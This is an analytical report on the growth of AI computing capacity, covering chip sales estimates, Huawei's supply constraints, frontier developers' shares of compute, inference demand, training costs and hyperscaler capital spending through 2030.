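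The limit on computing capacity is less strict than the limit on the number of chips. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 GB of memory, the same as the B300, but its 4-bit arithmetic is more than twice as fast, so the same amount of memory can support more compute. Designers can also use less memory per chip, though this reduces performance somewhat. Nvidia is already reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship because memory is expensive and in short supply.

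### How fast new compute is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them mostly from company accounts. Nvidia, for example, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue between chip models, using Nvidia executives' comments on which sold well, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price. At Epoch AI's average H100 price for 2024, about $28,000, a billion dollars of revenue corresponds to 35,000 chips. Its price range for that year, $25,000 to $32,000, gives 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

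Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of Google TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and a price based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Its numbers for Amazon depend on one company disclosure and indirect evidence, and are the least certain. It converts all chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds with 8-bit numbers. Most of its estimates have a 90% interval of about 1.5× in either direction. It counts chips when companies deliver them, which can be some time before they start running in a data center.

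Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China, which allows a partial check of Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, an error that affects the estimated stock of chips much more than its growth rate. If the estimates for the newest quarters were all 15% too low and the older ones were correct, growth over two years would be 2.7× a year instead of 2.5×.

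In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher rate, 3.3× a year since 2022. It described this as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* states that the researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Both rates therefore measure growth in new compute, not in the total stock. They differ mainly because the January rate includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production. For example, one year of growth at 6× followed by two at 2.5× averages 3.3× a year. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the January rate, compared with 16-fold at the recent rate.

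The sales database may also overstate growth since 2022, because it covers Nvidia from 2022 but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Those three supplied about 25% of the compute in the table in the first quarter of 2024, so a trend fitted across the start of that year would be too steep unless the researchers corrected for the missing earlier sales. The newer growth rate avoids this problem because it starts in 2024.

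Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter, so sales may have paused between chip generations.

According to Epoch AI, the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and sales that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock was about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so about 10 million were added during the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* more recently puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6× over a year, a pace that would bring the stock to nearly 40 million by the end of 2026. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. On a measure that also includes memory and communication between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6×.

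Broadcom's TPU shipments have recently grown much faster than the market. It delivered 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, while shipping about 65% more chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's revenue from all AI chips, including networking chips and custom chips for other companies, rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, and that Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the following quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that Broadcom has begun shipping a newer TPU and OpenAI's first chip. One quarter of rapid growth during a product launch is weak evidence of the long-run rate, but it does suggest that Google's suppliers found enough memory and packaging despite the shortage.

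### More chips and better chips

New compute grows when factories make more chips and when each chip becomes more powerful. Broadcom's doubling came mostly from more chips, since the average TPU it shipped was only about 1.2 times as powerful as in the quarter before. For Nvidia in 2023, the two effects were closer in size. Epoch AI's sales table implies that Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as in the last quarter of 2022, and that the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because the H100 was replacing the older A100. Together, these increases made the total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold 5.8 times as large.

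Nvidia now relies more on better chips to increase its total compute. Epoch AI expects its unit sales to grow only 31% in 2026, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. For Nvidia's compute to grow 2.5× that year, the average chip would have to become 1.9 times as powerful. That is possible in a year when customers switch to a new generation of chips, but difficult in other years.

The computing capacity a dollar of chips buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024. A B300, one of the Blackwell chips, costs about $40,000 but does the 8-bit work of 2.5 H100s, so the equivalent of one H100 now costs about $16,000.

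If sales of compute grow 2.5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending on chips must grow about 1.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for 44% of the growth in compute sales and additional spending for 56%. This split is rough because one trend starts in 2023 and the other in 2024, and because prices depend on Nvidia's profit margin as well as its engineering. If price-performance stayed flat for a year, as it nearly did before Blackwell, buyers would have to spend 2.5 times as much as the year before to maintain the same growth.

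Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year. In the same sales table, the Nvidia chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 drew about 1,025 watts per H100-equivalent and those sold a year later drew about 720 watts, so computing power per watt rose 42%. The rate at OpenAI's data centers appears slightly lower. Epoch AI estimates that their power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while their computing power grew about fourfold each year, so efficiency rose by about a third a year. With efficiency rising 1.4× a year and sales of compute 2.5×, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's.

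Nvidia advertises a much larger gain with Rubin, 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Rubin's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 2.3 to 3.7 times that of the B300, depending on which figures one compares. Faster arithmetic could not explain the whole gain even if the two chips drew equal power, so the advertised figure probably includes better use of memory and networks on particular tasks.

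### Which input limits China

China has little trouble supplying electricity to data centers but can't buy the best chips freely. Since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up there, counting chips made in China, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. US export controls caused much of this difference. China's experience can therefore help show how far ample power and new buildings make up for missing chips, but not what would limit American companies first.

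Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. The researchers measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power it could use. They checked this estimate against the capacity of the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

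These chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will start operating in late December 2026 and bring the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The operating buildings have 170 MW of IT power, about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the first section needed 1.4 kW per H100, and Nvidia's newer chips need even less for the same computation. China's abundant power therefore yields less computation per megawatt.

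One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but did not begin operating until May 2026. A shortage of chips could explain the delay, but so could ordinary work on cooling and servers. Production figures are better evidence of a shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, filling a 1 GW site would take about 665,000 of them, more than 80% of that year's shipments.

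Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Because these chips are weaker than Nvidia's, they will supply less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's chips. In September Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company could not satisfy demand even within China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use them for inference, not training.

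The supply of HBM limits Huawei's output most. Chinese memory makers can supply enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to obtain, and the rest depend on HBM that was smuggled or that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 export controls. Epoch AI expects those stockpiles to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

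Logic is a second constraint. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. Nvidia can therefore produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11× by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but the gap in compute per gigabyte to widen to 9×, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. Better access to memory would relieve Huawei's most immediate shortage, but its weaker logic would then limit it.

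## Who uses the chips, and for what

Training compute can grow 5× a year for a while even though sales of new compute grow only 2.5×, because a training run can use any working chip, not only those sold that year. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, faster than sales were growing, because manufacturers had sold so few AI chips before the surge of 2023. The leading developers also took a larger share of the stock and trained their models for longer. A developer whose fleet quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did, and whose runs become 1.4× longer each year can increase the compute of its runs 5.6× a year without using a larger fraction of its chips at once.

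A share of the stock can't rise above 100%, so the question is how much the leading developers already use.

### The leading developers' share

OpenAI is the only one of them that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You converted these figures into chips. An H100 takes about 1.45 kW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, takes about 2.09 kW but does the work of 2.5 H100s. The 1.9 GW would therefore power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all of OpenAI's chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Josh You estimated about 1.7 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix after a delay for installation.

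A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.6 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods share few inputs. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's power figure covers only IT equipment or whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance to the whole-site reading, which would lower the total to little more than a million.

The evidence for the other developers is weaker. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. OpenAI might have understated the figure, but Anthropic's reported compute spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower one. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, but around half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs products such as advertising.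 Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's research division, had 46% of the working chips, with a range from 32% to 67%. Meta's total is ambiguous in the same way, since about half of its chips are used to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The estimate for xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, is more reliable because the company has described its Colossus sites in some detail.

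| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |

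The five add up to about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, 4.2 times as many as a year earlier. To calculate their share, Josh You estimated how many of the world's chips were running. He estimated that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, more than Epoch AI's earlier figure of 15 million, but buyers need time to install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install its chips in early 2025 and later cut this to weeks. An average delay of one quarter would mean 16 million were running, and a delay of two quarters would mean 12 million.

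With 16 million working, the five had 38% of the world's working compute. With 12 million, they had about 47%. That share would be slightly more than half if the longer delay lowered only the world total, but it also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from the chips those companies bought. Both results are consistent with Josh You's conclusion that the five probably had less than half, though the second is only slightly below it.

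If the working stock tripled in 2025, the five developers' share rose from about 27% to 38% during the year. It is fairly clear that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares rose, but whether Google DeepMind's and Meta's did depends on 2024 allocations that Epoch AI had to guess. The remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommendation systems like Meta's, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

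### How long the share can keep rising

Josh You illustrated the remaining headroom with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had roughly 15–20% of working compute. If their combined compute grows by a factor a each year while the world's grows by a factor b, then:

share after t years = starting share × (a / b)^t

With a starting share of 20%, a = 4 and b = 3, the share grows by a third each year. It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Other assumptions change the timing considerably:

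| Case | Starting share | Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Share after 2.5 years | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh You's example | 20% | 4× | 3× | 41% | 4.8 |
| Smaller starting share | 15% | 4× | 3× | 31% | 5.8 |
| Slower growth in the world stock | 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 59% | 3.2 |
| Slower growth at the two developers | 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 29% | 9.0 |
| All five developers | 38% | 4× | 3× | 78% | 2.6 |

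The starting share matters less than the gap between the growth rates, because the gap compounds. The third case may be closest to the present on the supply side, since the world's compute capacity grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. Growth in the developers' own compute is harder to project. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Better chips increase the compute a dollar buys, but chip rents have been rising, and the two effects partly cancel.

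The five-developer case is the most worrying for anyone who expects fast scaling to last, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI want more compute too. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Google is to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips. Because both deals are between members of the group, neither changes the five developers' combined share, though the first brings Anthropic and OpenAI closer to their ceiling.

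Some of the apparent room to expand AI computing is also unavailable. Long contracts already tie up much of the cloud companies' capacity, and the companies have reasons to keep the rest for themselves. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly see it as a competitor.

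Once the developers' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Over three years, 4× annual growth multiplies compute by 64, while 2.6× multiplies it by 18. Josh You does not expect this slowdown to stop progress, because existing chips keep working, new ones keep improving, and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Keeping growth at 4× would require investment to more than double every year, from a base that may already be $1 trillion.

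### Final runs, experiments and users

Developers could also put more compute into their largest training runs by taking chips from their other work. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. About a quarter went to inference for users, and Denain and Wu estimate that roughly 7% went to the final training runs of released models. The remaining two thirds went to other research.

The share of compute used to serve users has since risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic, the two largest independent developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and users in 2025. The fall at Anthropic appears in its IPO prospectus, which Tom's Hardware analyses in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The table's 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which based them on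 press reports.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about 25% | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | at least 66% |

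These categories are imprecise. Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the 2026 split, and its research category includes Anthropic employees' own use of Claude. Such use is growing quickly in the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. These agents run on finished models, so this use is inference even though its purpose is research.

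A chip may also switch between serving users and training models within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reports that most of the chips in Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers that Anthropic uses, serve users. When demand falls in the evening, Anthropic uses some of them for training, then pauses those runs during the day.

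Because final runs use so little of a developer's total compute, they could in principle keep growing for some time after growth in the total slows. If final runs started at 7% of the total and grew 5× a year while the total grew 3×, their share would reach 19% after two years, 32% after three and 54% after four. By then the developer would have had to give up most of its experiments or most of its users. Experiments produce better training methods, so cutting them could make the larger final run worse.

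OpenAI shows no sign of having made that trade. The 100,000 chips that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Running them for three or four months would use about 4% of what that capacity could do in a year. A year's final runs include more than one model, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 7% for 2024, but it gives no reason to think that final runs have displaced other work. OpenAI's runs seem to have grown because the company has more chips.

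### The demand for inference

Serving users could take up chips that would otherwise be used for training. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how much text the world's chips could produce and compared it with demand. They imagined that all 3.4 million of the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's compute, were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

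A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB, which a rack of 72 GB200 chips can read in about 0.87 milliseconds. Each reading serves every request the rack is handling, so a rack with more users produces more text in total.

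Emberson and Sevilla calculate how long the rack needs to answer B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. While memory is the bottleneck, completing all the answers takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the time is 1.5B milliseconds, so adding users makes each of them wait longer without producing more text per second. After including a common technique for speeding up answers and calibrating their calculation on 111 measured runs, they estimate that a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

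Across all the chips this comes to 20 billion tokens a second. The total falls as requests get longer, to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens per request and 500 million at 128,000. AI agents that work on large software projects often send requests of that last length. Emberson and Sevilla expect capacity to grow about 3.4× a year in every case.

This estimate of demand relies on several proxies because no direct measure was available. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year. One estimate of the total for all providers has grown at about the same rate, to about 5 billion tokens a second. That total includes the text users send. A ratio of eight tokens sent for each one received implies an output of about 560 million tokens a second, which is one thirty-sixth of the capacity for short requests. If demand kept growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would take more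 than three years to catch up with supply.

Demand could exceed capacity, however, if requests are long. There are about 30 million software engineers, and a survey suggested that 47% of developers used AI every day. If those engineers used it as intensively as employees at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for requests of 128,000 tokens. Whether there is a shortage depends mostly on what people ask models to do.

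The tenfold growth figure is the least reliable number in the comparison. It includes tokens from models of every size, and part of the growth came from falling prices and improvements in smaller models, whereas the supply estimate holds the model fixed. More recent sales also suggest slower growth. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate, and that many companies have begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI. Growth of 45% a quarter still compounds to 4.4× a year.

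Supply has grown faster than Emberson and Sevilla expected. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6×. The estimate is based on how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for about 73% of this capacity but only half of the total peak arithmetic speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

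The measure describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, Blackwell chips reached about half the predicted output. A constant shortfall would not change the growth rate, but the rate is likely to fall. The latest Blackwell chip has 8 times the agent capacity of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, while Rubin should have about 2.2 times the capacity of that Blackwell chip. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, already less than the 4.6× growth of the whole stock.

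Prices suggest that compute for serving users was scarce in 2026. The July essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* puts short-term chip rents more than 40% above their February low and calculates that Google is paying SpaceX about twice the short-term rate. Anthropic limited customers' use of Claude. It rented Colossus 1 mainly to relax those limits, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

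Yet Anthropic did not respond by moving most of its compute from research to customers. The July essay's explanation is that developers expect today's models to look poor within a year and sell access to them largely to pay for better ones. A developer that put most of its compute into serving customers would in effect become a cloud company. Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, while demand exceeded what it could serve, it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. Its spending on serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold.

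## How much money the growth needs and where it comes from

### The cost of one run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4× a year between 2016 and 2023 (90% interval 2.0–2.9×). They used data on 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. For each run, they counted the value the hardware lost during training, as in the 100,000-chip example that came to $350 million, and added electricity. The most expensive publicly announced runs in their data were GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

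The researchers repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices. The resulting costs were about twice as high, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, but they grew almost as fast, at 2.5× a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs changed the growth rate more, raising it to about 3× a year. Google did not sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate their value.

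On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Staff costs are a large share of the total when it covers a model's whole development, including experiments. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues put research staff, including their pay in shares, at 29–49% of the total and computing hardware at 47–64%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers counted the contributors listed on each paper and, for most of the models, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so the staff share changed little.

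Company-wide spending shows a similar split. Compute made up 57–70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, according to *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on compute. The rest includes staff costs and other expenses, which Epoch AI could not separate.

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, based on GPT-4's $40 million growing 2.4× a year for almost four years. They also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, so none of them reached that figure. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4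 onwards, the largest run would cost nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027.

The largest known runs have cost much less. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used 100,000 chips, which cost around $46,500 each when bought in racks. With the 23% that Cottier and colleagues add for networking, the cluster would cost $5.7 billion. By their formula, a run of 90 to 120 days accounts for $450–600 million of that cost if the hardware is new, and about 28% less if it is a year old. Electricity adds $30–40 million. Astra's final run therefore probably cost $350–650 million, so the cost of OpenAI's largest runs has grown only 1.9–2.2× a year since GPT-4. This estimate is uncertain because the reports about Astra's hardware are, and it excludes any training after the reported run.

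### What the industry spends

A developer that rents its chips needs a cloud company to buy them first and build the data center that houses them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, spend most of this money as capital expenditure (capex). The figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Those for 2026 and 2027 are averages of analysts' forecasts.

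| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 1.35× |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.21× |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.97× |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.56× |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.73× |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | 1.87× |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1,100 billion | 1.4× |

The companies' own plans support the 2026 figure. When they reported third-quarter results, Alphabet forecast spending of $195–205 billion for the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, and Meta (2026) forecast $135–145 billion. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026), and Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The midpoints add up to $730 billion,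 excluding Oracle. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Alphabet has not given a capex figure for 2027, but its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that capex would increase significantly, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The figures for that year come from analysts, and Bank of America's estimate of up to $1,163 billion is close to the consensus.

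Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027, staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose by about half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, which gives some reason to doubt forecasts made four years ahead.

Investment in AI data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. National statistics have no category for AI hardware, so Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributed everything above it to AI. It then added official figures for data-center construction and its own estimate for network equipment. The total may include some ordinary office computing. The percentage overstates the contribution to US output because American companies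 import much of the equipment and GDP excludes imports.

### How fast spending would have to grow

The amount of compute that buyers get in a year equals what they spend multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. The growth rates are therefore linked:

growth in spending = growth in new compute ÷ growth in price-performance

If new compute grows 2.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, spending has to grow about 1.7× a year. Hyperscaler capex will have grown 1.72× a year between 2023 and 2026 if this year's forecast proves right. The match is closer than one would expect, because capex includes land and buildings while the price trend covers only chips, but it suggests that dividing compute growth by price-performance growth gives roughly the right rate of spending growth.

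The same division helps explain the conflicting figures for single runs. If training compute grows 5× a year, costs should grow 3.4×, close to Epoch AI's 3.5×. The compute used in OpenAI's largest known runs has grown only 3.0× a year since GPT-4, which implies cost growth of 2.0×, in the middle of the range estimated above for Astra.

Once the leading developers' share of the world's chips stops rising, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. Josh You of Epoch AI suggests AI capex of $1 trillion for 2027. Three years of growth at 2.68× a year would bring that to $19 trillion in 2030.

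Josh You describes $1 trillion as almost 1% of world output. The table assumes that world output is $110 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, reaching $134 trillion in 2030. The table also shows the effect of slower progress in chips, because Josh You's article uses a long-run improvement in price-performance of about 30% a year instead of 49%.

| Growth in new compute per year | Growth in price-performance per year | Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
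|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 1.49× | none | $1 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.68× | $4.7 trillion | 3.5% |
| 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.92× | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 4× | 1.49× | 2.68× | $19 trillion | 14% |
| 4× | 1.3× | 3.08× | $29 trillion | 22% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, in everything from housing to railways. Spending $19 trillion on AI in 2030 would take more than half of that investment unless people consumed much less. Josh You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even the present growth rate of 2.5× a year would require more than four times as much money in 2030 as in 2027. The first row corresponds to the analysts' plateau, in which spending would stay flat but better chips would still raise new compute by half every year.

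Besides assuming that world output grows, these projections treat the whole trillion as if it bought chips, although buildings and electrical equipment do not get cheaper at the same rate. This simplification matters less because chips also become about 1.4× as energy-efficient each year, so the same building holds more compute. A larger risk is that buyers trying to spend 2.7 times as much each year could bid up the price of memory and other scarce parts, so that each dollar buys less compute than the trend implies. On the other hand, total spending does not have to accelerate until the developers' share stops rising.

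### Cash flow, revenue and shares

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their expansion with money from advertising, software and cloud services. From mid-2023 to early 2026, the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent on capex grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before investment, grew about 23%. Epoch AI fitted these trends to the companies' filings and found that, if they continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet would not reach that point until early 2027, and Meta until the third quarter of that year.

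Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on capex. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this was 121% of its operating cash flow. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine accounted for more than half of that quarter's $9.1 billion shortfall. Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion in the same quarter, while Microsoft's is still positive.

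A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because its accounts spread the cost of a chip over the chip's working life. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison, but they need outside money to keep raising capex unless they run down their savings. FactSet (2026) describes all five as turning to debt, new shares and large leases. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter and still ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity by the time Epoch AI published its comparison. Together the five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports.

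The gap looks manageable in 2027, when hyperscalers would have a combined cash shortfall of about $163 billion under Bank of America's high estimate of capex, and outside money would have to cover about a seventh of the spending. But the gap would widen quickly if capex kept growing 1.7× a year and cash flow 1.23×. Starting from balance in 2026, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex in 2027, 48% in 2028 and 62% in 2029. If 2026 capex matches the forecast of $777 billion, the 2028 gap would be about $1.1 trillion. Hyperscalers that didn't borrow or sell shares could increase capex only as fast as their cash flow grew. They would still buy about 1.8 times as much new compute each year as the year before, provided that price-performance kept improving at 1.49× a year.

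The cloud companies count on AI developers to pay them back. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

Developers' revenue has risen even faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) tracks annualised revenue, which extrapolates a company's recent sales to a full year. For OpenAI and Anthropic combined, it rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's compute bill, at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's planned compute spending come to about $90 billion a year. Their combined sales now roughly cover what they pay for compute,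 but not staff and other costs as well. The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI's figure is a total for the whole year, and its rate of spending was probably higher by the autumn.

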